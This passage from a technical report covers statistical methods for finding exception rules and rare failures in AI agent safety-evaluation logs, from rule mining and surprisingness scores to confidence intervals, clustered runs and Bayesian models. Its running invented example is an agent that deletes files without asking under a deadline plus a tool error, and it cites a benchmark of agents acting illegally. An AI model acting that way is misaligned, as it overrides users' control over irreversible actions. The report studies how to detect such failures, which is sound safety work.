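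8. Add to Y a condition with a higher number than any already in it, and repeat from step 2. When there are none left to add, move on to the next Y.

Adding only higher-numbered conditions prevents the program from building the same Y or Z twice in a different order.

For exception A, the program takes "deadline" as Y and finds 2,000 runs, of which 1,920 (96%) are safe, so it has a strong rule. Within those runs it tries "tool error" as Z, which leaves 40 runs, 34 of them unsafe. It then looks up all 1,000 runs with a tool error and finds that 50 (5%) are unsafe. This is well below the ceiling, so it reports the exception.

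Later, the program will find A again, this time starting from the tool error. "Tool error, so safe" also qualifies as a strong rule, though only just, with 1,000 runs and a confidence of 95%, and adding a deadline reverses it. Suzuki and Kodratoff's program saves time by checking both versions at once, since they use mostly the same counts. Whoever reads the results should treat the two versions as one finding.

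In a safety log, a minimum count of unsafe runs can rule out far more groups than a minimum group size. Suppose an exception must cover at least 40 runs instead of three. It then needs at least 32 unsafe runs (80% of 40). A group of 1,000 runs with the average unsafe rate has only 30, so the program can abandon it immediately, even though it is 25 times the minimum size. With a minimum of three runs, a group needs only three unsafe runs to stay in the search, so the program has to examine many more combinations.

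In Suzuki and Żytkow's tests on 15 standard datasets, the benefit of pruning varied widely. Without pruning, their program examined 5% more combinations on two of the datasets but 285% more on the mushroom dataset. They used a support floor of 2.5% for all rules, so these figures are only a rough guide to a search with a separate, much lower floor for exceptions.

The same tests show how much the output depends on the thresholds. Suzuki and Żytkow looked for eleven types of pattern, including the one that A follows, in which two conditions each lead to the usual outcome but their combination does not. This type was among the rarest, yet the program found more than 10,000 examples in one dataset. Several other types passed 100,000 in eleven datasets. The thresholds were loose. A common rule needed a confidence of only 70%, and a combination counted as an exception at 60% or less. Someone looking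 for real reversals would set them much further apart.

Pruning also works for numeric columns, such as the length of a deadline. Suzuki and Żytkow divide the values into four bins with roughly equal numbers of rows and try the widest ranges first. If a range of three neighbouring bins contains too few rows, the program can skip every narrower range inside it.

Many programs for shop data use a breadth-first search instead, which finds all the single items that pass the floor, then all the pairs, then all the triples. That works when each basket contains only a few of the thousands of items on sale. Suzuki and Żytkow expect the combinations at each level to take up too much memory in an ordinary table, where every row has a value in every column. A depth-first search needs to store only the current combination.

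### The mushroom search

Suzuki and Kodratoff ran such a program on real mushroom records and presented the search at a 1998 conference in Nantes. Besides the separate minimums for support, the search required a confidence of at least 80% for the strong rule, 100% for the exception, and at most 50% for the reference rule. The rules could have up to three features in total. The program kept the five most surprising results, measured by how unlikely such a clean reversal would be.

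All five were exceptions to the same strong rule, that mushrooms with narrow gills are poisonous. Suzuki and Kodratoff's results were as follows.

| Features added to narrow gills | Mushrooms with all the features (all edible) | Edible share of all mushrooms with the added features |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarging stalk, grows singly | 72 | at most 28.0% |
| No bruising, grows singly | 72 | at most 15.6% |
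| Close gills, fibrous stalk below the ring | 48 | at most 33.9% |
| Bulbous root, brown stalk below the ring | 48 | at most 17.5% |
| Chocolate-coloured spores | 48 | at most 4.1% |

The first row is the exception described at the start of this report. Narrow gills are a sign of poison, and so is an enlarging stalk together with solitary growth. Mushrooms with all three features are safe to eat, but someone who treated each sign as a separate warning would be most confident that these were poisonous.

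The reference figure also shows that the two added features, an enlarging stalk and solitary growth, are common enough elsewhere for a fair comparison. If the 72 edible mushrooms make up less than 28.0% of the mushrooms with both features, then at least 258 mushrooms have both, and at least 186 of those do not have narrow gills.

The "at least" and "at most" figures allow for sampling error. They are a lower limit for the strong rule and an upper limit for the reference rule, both calculated at the 90% confidence level. That level applies to each pair of rules separately, not to the whole search. The exception's 100% is the observed share, with no allowance for sampling error.

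Suzuki's previous program, PEDRE, made the same allowance for the exception but required it to cover at least 5% of the mushrooms. The strong rule in its published example was much weaker, with a lower limit of 70.3%, against 86.6% for the first row of the table. It was weaker because every mushroom covered by the exception is a counterexample to the strong rule. The exception covered at least 5.1% of all mushrooms and the strong rule at least 21.3%, so roughly a quarter of the strong rule's own mushrooms contradicted it. With the looser requirements, the exception in the first row covers only about 3% of the narrow-gilled mushrooms, so the strong rule can be more reliable. If every exception had been required to cover at least 1% of all mushrooms, or 82 mushrooms, all five would have been excluded.

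The five results probably amount to fewer than five separate discoveries. The first two groups have the same size and share two features, so they may be the same 72 mushrooms described in two ways. The records are also less independent than they look, because they describe hypothetical specimens of only 23 species from a field guide. If all 72 belong to one species, they raise the same problem as exception C.

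### Searching with and without stated beliefs

The mushroom search was undirected, meaning the program found both the strong rules and the exceptions. In a directed search, people state their beliefs, and the program looks only for patterns that contradict those beliefs.

Padmanabhan and Tuzhilin (1998), in *A Belief-Driven Method for Discovering Unexpected Patterns*, tested a directed search on 87,437 records of soft drink purchases, each with 36 features. They compiled 15 beliefs. Some came from experts, and the others were learned from the data by a program and approved by an expert. One belief was that shoppers with children tend to buy regular rather than diet drinks. This was generally true, but when the shop had a large advertisement, these shoppers bought diet drinks.

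Their program first adds conditions to a belief until it finds groups with the opposite outcome. For the belief that professionals shop mostly at weekends, it found that professionals shop more on weekdays in December. It then removes the belief's own conditions to check whether the added ones alone predict the opposite outcome. In this case they did, because shoppers in general shopped more on weekdays in December.

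Suzuki's search would discard the exception about professionals if the reference rule, "In December, so weekdays", had a confidence above the ceiling. Padmanabhan and Tuzhilin report both rules and leave the reader to decide which is the better explanation. Their approach has an advantage for a safety team, which would want to know if tool errors alone made an agent delete files, even though Suzuki's definition would exclude that finding. A team that uses Suzuki's ceiling should therefore also look for single conditions with a high unsafe rate.

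The directed search produced about 600 rules, while a standard search of the same data produced more than 40,000. This is strong evidence that stating beliefs reduces the number of rules to read, but not that the 600 include every rule worth finding. Padmanabhan and Tuzhilin did not count the useful rules among the other 40,000, and a search that starts from 15 beliefs can't find exceptions to any other belief.

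An undirected search avoids that gap, but it returns many rules that experts already know. Suzuki describes a search of records from 140 meningitis patients that found 169 pairs of strong rules and exceptions. One doctor, who was also Suzuki's co-author on the study, scored each pair from 1 to 5. The average was 2.7 for usefulness but only 2.0 for novelty. The 72 pairs that predicted one of the diagnosis columns averaged 1.1 for novelty, so the doctor found practically nothing new in almost half of the output. Four pairs about another column scored 4.0 for novelty and 3.5 for usefulness.

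A safety team can use the claims it already makes about its model as starting beliefs. Suppose a team claims that its agent asks before deleting files even when it is short of time. This claim fixes Y in the search above as "the task states a deadline", so the program can start at step 5 and has to add only one condition, the tool error, to find exception A.

A broader claim, such as "the agent always asks before an irreversible action", applies to every run, so Y is empty and the program has to add both the deadline and the tool error to reach A. The ceiling on the reference rule also stops working, because the exception and the reference rule are identical when Y is empty. The team would have to drop the ceiling and check separately whether the deadline or the tool error is enough by itself. Broad claims leave fewer gaps, but they make a directed search almost as large as an undirected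 one.

Claims also need to include the exceptions the team already accepts. Padmanabhan and Tuzhilin assume that a belief should hold in every reasonably large part of the data. In their working paper's example, someone who believes that birds fly but knows that penguins don't should state the belief as "birds other than penguins fly". Similarly, if an agent may delete files without asking when the user has already given permission, the claim should include that exception. Otherwise the search will report permitted deletions as exceptions.

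Sometimes the claim itself is wrong. One of the 15 beliefs about shoppers was that retired people tend to use coupons, and the data directly contradicted it. It makes sense to check each claim against the whole log before looking for exceptions, since a claim that fails in most runs needs correcting first.

Writing down beliefs takes work, and people may leave out beliefs that seem too obvious to mention. Bui-Thi, Meysman and Laukens therefore propose a method that detects beliefs automatically from the data and uses them to find unexpected patterns. This saves effort but brings the method closer to an undirected search, because a regularity in the log is not necessarily something anyone believed or promised.

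The two approaches can share the same code, so a team has little reason to choose only one. It can first search for exceptions to its claims, because a reversal there would mean that something it has told users is false, and then run the undirected search for conditions that no claim covers. The team should write down its claims, like its definitions of labels, before anyone looks at the results.

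## Ranking exceptions by how surprising they are

A search with thresholds low enough to find exception B can return thousands of other exceptions, and a safety team may have time to read the transcripts for only about twenty of them. Sorting the list by confidence or lift would rank B, which is based on three runs, above A, which is based on forty. Data-mining researchers have proposed dozens of other scores, which differ in how they define surprise and how much weight they give to group size.

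### The J-measure

Smyth and Goodman (1992), in *An Information Theoretic Approach to Rule Induction from Databases*, rank rules by how much information they carry. The unit is the bit, the amount of information that settles a question with two equally likely answers. For a rule Y → x, the calculation is:

j = p(x|Y) × log₂[p(x|Y) / p(x)] + p(x′|Y) × log₂[p(x′|Y) / p(x′)]

J = p(Y) × j

Here p(x) is the outcome's share of all rows, p(x|Y) is the rule's confidence, and p(Y) is the share of rows that meet the rule's conditions. j is zero when the confidence equals the outcome's overall share, and grows with the difference between them. Rare outcomes count for more, so a rule with 100% confidence has a j of 5.1 bits if its outcome occurs in 3% of rows, but 1 bit if it occurs in half of them. Multiplying j by p(Y) gives more weight to rules that apply often.

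Smyth and Goodman illustrate this with invented reptiles, 35% of which are snakes. The rule "lives in the desert, so snake" has a confidence of 62.5% and a J of 0.09. Adding "has no legs" raises the confidence to 100% and J to 0.38, even though the rule now covers fewer reptiles. Then dropping the desert condition raises J to 0.53, because the rule covers more reptiles and its confidence stays at 100%. The J-measure therefore gives lower scores to rules with superfluous conditions, which is useful when a search reports the same group several times with such conditions attached.

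Exception A has a j of 3.7 bits and covers 0.4% of the runs, so its J is 0.0148. Exception B has a higher j, 5.1 bits, but covers only 0.03% of the runs, so its J is 0.0015, about a tenth of A's.

In 1996, Suzuki and Shimura scored each pair of a strong rule and its exception by multiplying their J-measures, as Suzuki explains. The product is high only if both rules are informative. This works well for the mushroom data, where about half the mushrooms are poisonous and a strong rule with 87% confidence has a j of about 0.4 bits, but it works badly for a safety log. Of the runs covered by the strong rule behind B, 97% are safe, exactly the average for the log, so the rule's J and the product are both zero, however extreme the exception. The strong rule behind A gets a tiny positive score only because runs with a deadline are slightly less safe than average, and J ignores the direction of the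 difference. For a log in which nearly all runs are safe, it seems better to use the exception's J-measure alone.

### Intensity of implication

Suzuki and Kodratoff's 1998 score starts from the counterexamples. A counterexample to an exception is a row that follows the strong rule after all, such as a safe run in A. If the added condition made no difference, the expected number of counterexamples would be:

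λ = rows in the exception × share of the strong rule's rows without the exception's outcome

For A this is 40 × 0.96, or 38.4 safe runs, but the log has only 6. Intensity of implication is one minus the probability of finding so few:

φ = 1 − Σ λᵏe^(−λ) / k!, summed from k = 0 to the observed number of counterexamples

The sum uses the Poisson distribution, a standard approximation for counts of rare events. A score near 1 means that so few counterexamples would be very unlikely by chance. But Suzuki and Kodratoff found that exceptions with more than 20 rows and few counterexamples nearly all score 1, which makes ranking them impossible. They therefore take the logarithm of the probability:

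φ′ = −ln(Σ λᵏe^(−λ) / k!)

When an exception has no counterexamples, φ′ is simply λ.

For comparison, *A Critical Review of Rule Surprisingness Measures* (Carvalho, Freitas and Ebecken, 2003) describes a score called information change, simplified from one by Hussain and colleagues. It measures the extra bits needed to describe the outcomes in the combined group using the separate rates for each condition. The table assumes that the conditions added in B and C have a 3% unsafe rate by themselves.

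| Score | A (34 of 40 unsafe) | B (3 of 3) | C (5 of 5, one task) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information change, in bits | 7.0 | 10.1 | 10.1 |
| J-measure of the exception, in bits | 0.0148 | 0.0015 | 0.0025 |
| Product of the two J-measures | 0.000007 | 0 | 0 |
| Intensity of implication (φ) | above 0.999999 | 0.946 | 0.992 |
| Logarithmic version (φ′) | 22.9 | 2.9 | 4.9 |

Information change does not account for group size, so it ranks B and C above A. The other scores rank A first, as most readers would. The J-measure of the exception and both versions of intensity also rank C above B, which is wrong because C's five runs all come from one task.

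Carvalho and colleagues point out that intensity of implication rises with the size of the dataset even if every proportion stays the same. They consider this an advantage, and it is one when each row is a separate observation. But if a developer ran every task in an evaluation log ten times instead of five, and C's task failed every time, C's φ′ would double to 9.7 without evidence from a second task. Counting each task once brings C down to 0.97 and leaves B at 2.9.

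The Poisson approximation also fits exceptions poorly. It works for events that are individually rare, but a counterexample to B is a safe run, and 97% of runs are safe. It gives a 5.4% probability of finding no safe runs among B's three, but the exact probability is 27 in a million. An exact calculation would raise φ′ to 10.5 for B and roughly 100 for A. A would still rank above B, but the approximate φ′ can't be converted back into a p-value.

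Among exceptions without counterexamples, φ′ mostly measures size, although it is meant to measure surprise. All five of the top mushroom exceptions were of this kind, and those covering 72 mushrooms scored 63.7 while those covering 48 scored 42.4. Suzuki and Kodratoff also searched the standard shuttle dataset of 58,000 records. The top exception covered 2,400 records and contradicted a strong rule with a confidence of at least 72.9%. The second contradicted a better rule, with a confidence of at least 83.6%, but covered only 555 records and scored less than a third as much.

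### Reliable exceptions or surprising ones

Ranking cannot recover an exception that the thresholds have already removed. PEDRE, the stricter program that preceded the 1998 mushroom search, found reliable exceptions but had to accept weaker strong rules. Suzuki and Kodratoff write that it "has lost surprise while gaining reliability." Their 1998 program gave up reliability to gain surprise, by no longer allowing for sampling error in the exception itself.

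The formula for PEDRE's allowance gives a lower limit of 100% for the confidence of any exception without counterexamples, whether it covers three rows or three thousand. The protection against tiny groups came instead from the lower limit on support. For B that limit would be less than one run, so B would fail even a minimum of three runs.

Suzuki and Kodratoff consider both approaches valuable and recommend choosing according to the goal. A team looking for early warnings can use the looser version if it is able to rerun the conditions it finds, but reporting an exception from the log alone requires something closer to PEDRE.

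### When the parts point the other way

Another way to spot a notable combination is to compare it with its parts. Liu, Hsu and Ma proposed a way to do this in 1999, which Suzuki relates to the search for exceptions. Their method gives each rule a direction, which is 0 if a chi-squared test for association finds no link between the conditions and the outcome. If it finds one, the direction is 1 when the lift is above 1 and −1 when it is below.

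A combination with direction 1 is a direction-setting rule if its two parts have one of these pairs of directions:

- 0 and 0
- −1 and −1
- −1 and 0
- −1 and 1

A combination is surprising if neither part predicts the outcome on its own, or if at least one predicts the opposite. It is unremarkable if both parts predict the outcome, or if one does and the other is neutral. In experiments on 30 datasets, the method greatly reduced the number of rules.

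The test rejects exception A when we apply it to the invented log with "unsafe" as the outcome. Deadlines have a lift of 1.33 and tool errors a lift of 1.67, and both links pass the chi-squared test at the 5% level, so both parts of A have direction 1. A's own 40 runs cause the rejection, as they did with Suzuki's 2006 thresholds. Without those runs, deadlines have direction 0, tool errors only just have direction −1, and A qualifies.

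Suzuki and Żytkow arrived at their eleven types by trying to list every way to combine two common rules with an exception, using three statements x, y and z. Twelve candidates had a single statement as the exception's condition. Three of these contradicted themselves, three only described one group lying inside another, and two were duplicates, which left four. Another nine candidates joined two statements in the exception's condition, and removing two duplicates left seven.

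Before running any searches, they judged five of the types to be strong exceptions. One is a broken chain. For example, penguins are birds and birds usually fly, but penguins do not. Another is the type that A follows. The searches of 15 datasets then found these five types far less often than most of the others. In one table of 1,000 records, the program found 17.6 million patterns, and only about 73,000 (0.4%) belonged to the five types.

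The counts are weak evidence for Suzuki's suspicion that rarity and interest are connected, though the connection is plausible. In four of the five types, the exception logically contradicts at least one of the other rules, so the pattern can occur only if the counterexamples are concentrated in a small part of the data. The definitions alone would therefore make such patterns rare. Also, no expert rated whether the ones in the 15 datasets were worth finding.

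### Whether experts agree with the scores

In the meningitis study, the doctor rated the pairs of rules for validity, novelty, unexpectedness and usefulness. Validity meant agreeing with medical knowledge, novelty meant being absent from it, and unexpectedness meant partly contradicting it. The table gives the average scores out of 5 for all pairs and for three of the columns that the rules predicted.

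| Predicted column | Pairs | Validity | Novelty | Unexpectedness | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 169 | 2.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| CT_FIND | 36 | 3.3 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Diag2 | 72 | 3.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 2.6 |
| KERNIG | 4 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |

All 169 pairs contain a reversal, because the search returns only reversals, but their average unexpectedness score was only 2.0, so a pattern can reverse in the data without surprising someone who knows the subject. More surprising rules were not always more useful, either. The doctor found the Diag2 rules fairly useful despite knowing nearly all of them, and the KERNIG rules less useful despite their novelty. Suzuki and Tsumoto (2000), in *Evaluating Hypothesis-Driven Exception-Rule Discovery with Medical Data Sets*, conclude that the method is effective at finding valid, novel and surprising knowledge. The averages support this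 for some of the predicted columns but not for the list as a whole. They also don't show whether a ranking would have put the best pairs first.

A Japanese study, *医学知識発見におけるルールの興味深さ指標の評価*, compared forty scores with a medical expert's ratings of rules about meningitis and hepatitis. Five scores, including accuracy and relative risk, gave reasonable and stable estimates of the expert's interest for both diseases. Relative risk is the rate of the outcome inside the group divided by the rate outside it. In the invented log it is about 32 for A and 34 for B, so even this score would rank B, which rests on three runs, above A, which rests on forty. A ranked list needs to reflect the strength of the evidence as well as how interesting a rule is.

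Human ratings are an imperfect standard too. Ohsaki and colleagues note that a person's interest in a rule depends partly on the rules they have already read. A reviewer who has seen ten exceptions about deadlines may therefore find the eleventh boring, even if it is the most serious. Abe, Tsumoto and colleagues (2015) explore using learning algorithms to help people evaluate rules from a set of objective scores in *Evaluating Learning Algorithms to Support Human Rule Evaluation*. This could help a team that has already rated many exceptions, but the algorithm would learn the raters' habits as well as their judgement. Zimmermann observes that researchers have not agreed on how well any of these scores recover real patterns, largely because the quality of data-mining results is hard to evaluate.

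Exception rules can be tested without an expert by checking whether they improve predictions. Bui-Thi, Meysman and Laukens (2020), in *Clustering association rules to build beliefs and discover unexpected patterns*, trained a classifier on part of each of five datasets and let exception rules found by Suzuki's method overrule it on the rest. The F1 score for the rarer outcome improved on four datasets and fell very slightly on the fifth. The largest gain, from 0.021 to 0.684, came on records of email network traffic, where only about 1.2% of the training records were attacks. Failures are also rare in safety logs. However, the classifier alone had missed almost all the attacks, so there was a lot of room for improvement. A rule can also predict well without being new to anyone.

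### Severity of harm

None of these scores accounts for how much harm a failure does. In the invented log, deleting a temporary file without asking counts the same as deleting a customer's only backup. Suzuki's general definition of the search for exceptions allows criteria from outside the data, such as expected profit, and severity could be added in the same way.

Suppose each failure in A wastes one hour of work and each failure in B wastes 1,000. If both exceptions are real, A wastes 34 hours per 10,000 runs and B wastes 3,000. B would deserve as much attention as A even if it had only about a 1% chance of being real. The comparison also depends on how often each set of conditions occurs in actual use.

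Teams rarely have figures this precise, and multiplying φ′ by an invented harm score would give a number with no clear meaning. A simpler method is to define three or four levels of severity before the search, have the judge record the level of each unsafe run, and rank the exceptions separately within each level. The team can then read further down the list for the worst level, where even three runs justify some attention. B's conditions are easy to recreate, so a team worried about them can run more tasks instead of arguing about B's rank.

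## How little a small group of runs can show

All three runs in exception B are unsafe, but with so few runs, B's true unsafe rate could be far below 100%. The true rate is the share of runs that would be unsafe if the developer ran the agent on a very large number of tasks that meet B's conditions. The calculations for a single exception don't account for the number of rules searched, which needs a separate correction.

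### The rates that fit a small count

If runs are independent and each has a probability p of being unsafe, the probability of exactly k unsafe runs out of n is:

P(k) = [n! / (k! (n − k)!)] × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

If B's true unsafe rate is p, the chance of three unsafe runs out of three is p³. A true rate of 50% would produce this result 12.5% of the time, which is too often to rule that rate out. A rate of 37% would produce it 5% of the time, and lower rates would do so less often, so 37% is the one-sided 95% lower bound. Bounds calculated this way for many samples will be above the true rate at most 5% of the time.

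The exact two-sided 95% interval, also called the Clopper-Pearson interval, allows 2.5% for error at each end. Its lower end is the rate at which a result at least as high as the one in the log would occur 2.5% of the time, and its upper end is the rate at which a result at least as low would occur that often.

| Exception | Unsafe runs | One-sided 95% lower bound | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
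| A | 34 of 40 | 73% | 70% to 94% |
| B | 3 of 3 | 37% | 29% to 100% |
| C | 5 of 5 (if independent) | 55% | 48% to 100% |

B's entire interval is far above 3%, so if B were the only rule tested, it would be good evidence that its conditions raise the unsafe rate. It would be poor evidence of a reversal, because the interval includes rates below 50%. If every run is unsafe, the one-sided lower bound exceeds 50% only with five or more independent runs, and exceeds the search's 80% confidence threshold only with 14 or more. A is clearly a reversal if its runs are independent, though its true unsafe rate may be below 80%.

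Many evaluations use a simpler formula, rate ± 1.96 × √(rate × (1 − rate) / n). It gives 74% to 96% for A but 100% to 100% for B, which implies no uncertainty after only three runs. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated 80,000 evaluations with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions to test how often such intervals contain the true rate. Even with 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by drawing repeatedly from the observed results, also performed badly. For B it again gives 100% to 100%, because every draw from three unsafe runs is unsafe.

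Bowyer and colleagues find the exact interval wider than necessary. They recommend either the Wilson interval, an approximation that works well in small samples, or a Bayesian interval that starts by treating all rates as equally likely. Both give about 71% to 93% for A, close to the exact result. For B, the Wilson interval starts at 44%, the Bayesian one at 40% and the exact one at 29%. The true rates in their simulations were spread evenly between 0 and 100%, which suits the Bayesian method particularly well. The exact interval has at least 95% coverage at any true rate, so it seems the safer choice for a group as small as B.

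### Comparing an exception with simpler rules

A high unsafe rate in group A does not show that both of the group's conditions matter. An analyst can check whether they do with Fisher's exact test, which compares the runs in the group with other runs.

Imagine the 2,000 runs with a deadline as a deck of cards, 80 of them marked "unsafe". If tool errors made no difference, the 40 runs with a tool error would be like 40 cards dealt at random, and on average 1.6 of them would be marked. The p-value is the share of all possible deals that contain at least 34 marked cards:

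p = Σ C(80, k) × C(1,920, 40 − k) / C(2,000, 40), summed from k = 34 to 40

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b cards from a.

The test for B is simple enough to do by hand. If B's strong rule covers 2,000 runs and 60 are unsafe, the probability that three runs drawn at random without replacement are all unsafe is 60/2,000 × 59/1,999 × 58/1,998, or 26 in a million. This is almost the same as B's earlier p-value of 27 in a million.

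Exception A needs two tests, one for each of its conditions.

| Comparison group | Unsafe in A | Unsafe in comparison group | p-value if runs are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other runs with a deadline | 34 of 40 (85%) | 46 of 1,960 (2.3%) | about 3 × 10⁻⁴⁵ |
| Other runs with a tool error | 34 of 40 (85%) | 16 of 960 (1.7%) | about 9 × 10⁻⁴⁵ |

Suppose tool errors made the agent unsafe 85% of the time, with or without a deadline. The first test would still give a tiny p-value, because the other runs with a deadline have no tool error. The second test would show that the deadline makes no difference. A developer who ran only the first test might fix the agent's behaviour under deadlines but leave the fault in place when there is no deadline.

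*A Tutorial on Statistically Sound Pattern Discovery* (Hämäläinen and Webb, 2017) describes the same danger in medicine. If a group of genes causes a disease, a search will also find rules that combine those genes with irrelevant ones, and doctors might then offer preventive care only to patients who have the whole combination. The remedy is to test a rule against every simpler version of itself and keep it only if all the p-values are small. A rule with three conditions has six simpler versions, three with one condition and three with two.

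Some added conditions seem to improve a rule only by chance. In an invented example from Hämäläinen and Webb, 80.0% of people who do sports have no heart disease, compared with 80.8% of women who do sports. The rule for women has higher confidence, but the difference is too small to show that being a woman matters. Suzuki's ceiling on the reference rule wouldn't reliably catch such cases, because it is fixed regardless of the number of runs.

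The chi-squared test is a common substitute for Fisher's test, but it is an approximation that needs an expected count of at least five in every cell of the table. A's expected number of unsafe runs is only 1.6. Hämäläinen and Webb report that some rules selected with chi-squared did not hold at all in test data, while Fisher's test was much more reliable. Fisher's test is conservative in small samples, so it will miss some real exceptions.

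### Five attempts at one task

Exception C's p-value of about 2 in 100 million assumes independent runs, but all five runs come from one task. If 3% of tasks failed on every attempt and the rest never failed, a randomly chosen task would have a 3% chance of failing all five runs, which is more than a million times the p-value.

C's five runs are still useful evidence about that task. If the attempts are independent, the agent probably fails on it more than half the time. Across all tasks that meet C's conditions, though, the runs amount to one failure in one task, which gives a one-sided lower bound of only 5% on the failure rate.

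Most repeated runs fall somewhere between full independence and exact repetition. Let r be the correlation between two runs of the same task, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always have the same outcome. The variance of the total for m runs includes m terms for the individual runs and m(m − 1) terms for the pairs, each r times as large. The total therefore varies 1 + (m − 1)r times as much as it would with independent runs. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, takes this factor from survey sampling, where it is known as Kish's design effect. Dividing the number of runs by it gives the effective sample size:

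effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

Exception A has n = 40 runs and m = 5 runs per task. The table gives exact intervals for the nearest whole-number results.

| Correlation r | Effective number of runs | Nearest result | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 34 of 40 | 70% to 94% |
| 0.5 | about 13 | 11 of 13 | 55% to 98% |
| 1 | 8 | 7 of 8 | 47% to 99.7% |

The correlation in A can't be exactly 1, because the number of unsafe runs would then be a multiple of five, and it is 34. Its size depends on how those 34 runs are spread over the eight tasks. If the tasks had 5, 5, 5, 4, 4, 4, 4 and 3 unsafe runs, there would be no sign of correlation. If six tasks had five unsafe runs each, one had four and one had none, r would be about 0.8, and the 40 runs would give about as much information as nine independent runs. Any estimate of r from only eight tasks is rough.

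The formula also implies a limit on how much repeats can add. If r is 0.5, eight tasks are never worth more than 16 independent runs (8 / 0.5), even if the developer repeats each one a thousand times. Forty new tasks run once each would be worth 40 independent runs.

### Allowing for repeats

The simplest remedy is to count tasks instead of runs. Suppose the analyst decides in advance to call a task unsafe if at least three of its five runs are unsafe. Then at least six of A's eight tasks must be unsafe, because five unsafe tasks could have at most 25 unsafe runs and the other three at most six. The other 392 tasks with a deadline have 46 unsafe runs in total, so at most 15 of those tasks can be unsafe. At most five of the other 192 tasks with a tool error can be unsafe.

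Even in this least favourable case, Fisher's test gives p-values of about 2.6 × 10⁻⁷ against the other deadline tasks and 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ against the other tool-error tasks. These are much larger than 10⁻⁴⁴ but very small, so A still passes the test. The size of the effect is much less certain, because six unsafe tasks out of eight give an exact confidence interval of 35% to 97% for the unsafe rate. Counting tasks leaves B unchanged and reduces C to a single observation.

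Counting tasks discards some information, since a task with three unsafe runs counts the same as one with five. Clustered standard errors use the individual runs but widen the margin of error when runs of the same task resemble each other:

clustered error = √[ordinary error² + (1/n²) × Σ (yᵢ − ȳ)(yⱼ − ȳ)]

Each y is 1 for an unsafe run and 0 for a safe one, ȳ is the average y, and the sum covers all ordered pairs of different runs from the same task. If six of A's tasks always fail and one never does, the standard error rises from 5.6 to 11.6 percentage points.

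*EU-Agent-Bench* (2025), which tests whether agents act illegally under EU law, applies this method to task families. Its 600 requests are variations on 60 originals, and an agent attempts each request ten times. The analysis averages each request's ten attempts, then clusters the requests by their original, so it doesn't count all 6,000 runs as independent evidence.

Clustered errors work best with many clusters. *GYROval* cites a usual minimum of about 50, and with 11 to 20 clusters a test that should raise a false alarm 5% of the time does so 8% to 12% of the time. A has only eight clusters. Adding and subtracting 1.96 times its clustered error would give a range of 62% to 108%, but a rate cannot exceed 100%. In the simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, clustered errors were too small when data were scarce. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, uses a bootstrap that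 draws whole tasks instead of single runs. This accounts for repeated runs of the same task, but eight tasks are still very few to draw from.

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, advises against bootstrap intervals for fewer than 100 items and recommends the Wilson interval for pass/fail scores. Arawjo's evalstats software reports no statistics below 15 items. If each task is one item, that rule excludes all three exceptions, including A. The cutoff is a cautious default for comparing models and prompts, so a safety team could reasonably investigate A anyway. The software also has a Wilson interval for repeated runs, but Arawjo leaves its validation to future work.

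Hierarchical models estimate the effects of conditions and tasks together. A simple one for the invented log would be:

log-odds of an unsafe run = baseline + effect of the conditions + effect of the task

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio between the chance of an unsafe run and the chance of a safe one. The model assumes that the task effects come from a common distribution and estimates how widely they vary. If they vary a lot, repeating one task adds little evidence about the conditions. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) presents such a model as a generalisation of clustered errors.

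Government institutes have started to recommend this approach. In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) present a Bayesian version from the UK AI Security Institute for data with repeats grouped by task and tasks grouped by subject area. They say that it gives stable estimates even with fewer than 20 data points. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) recommends related models and shows how they can estimate the difficulty of each task. Bowyer and colleagues also found that, of the methods they tried, only a Bayesian model with task effects gave correct coverage for clustered data at every sample size, though they had simulated the data from the same model.

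The models get this stability from partial pooling, which moves each group's estimate towards the average and moves the smallest groups' estimates most. As a rough illustration, suppose a model gives the overall unsafe rate of 3% the same weight as ten extra runs. B's estimate, based on 3 runs, falls from 100% to 25% (3.3 / 13), while A's, based on 40, falls from 85% to 69% (34.3 / 50). Lowering B's estimate this much is sensible with so few runs, but pooling will also hide a real exception if the model assumes that groups hardly differ.

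With so few runs, the starting assumption strongly affects the result. In their worked examples, Luettgau and colleagues assume that groups typically differ by about 0.1 on the log-odds scale. Exception A differs from the other deadline runs by more than five. Their examples have hundreds or thousands of answers per group, enough to outweigh the assumption, but an analyst who copied it for a group of 40 runs would almost rule out exceptions like A in advance. Luettgau and colleagues recommend simulating data from the assumptions before fitting the model, which would reveal this problem.

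### Failures that a few runs miss

A small group of runs can also make an unsafe condition look safe. If the true unsafe rate is p, the probability that all n runs are safe is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper confidence limit on the unsafe rate when no unsafe runs were seen. That limit is about 45% after five runs and about 2% after 150.

A search can miss a real exception even when some of the runs matching that exception are unsafe. Suppose the true unsafe rate is 85%, the runs are independent, and the search requires at least 80% of the matching runs in the log to be unsafe. With three runs, all three have to be unsafe, which happens 61% of the time, so the search misses the exception in 39% of logs. With 40 runs, it still misses the exception in 14% of logs.

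Broadwater and Broadwater measured how many failures five runs miss. They gave 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a safety benchmark based on regulations and company policies, to two small models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3n E4B. Each model answered every prompt five times, and then 150 times in a separate experiment.

| | Qwen, 5 answers | Qwen, 150 answers | Gemma, 5 answers | Gemma, 150 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
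| Unsafe answers | 7.50% | 7.54% | 0.63% | 0.63% |
| Prompts with at least one unsafe answer | 771 | 1,554 | 84 | 290 |

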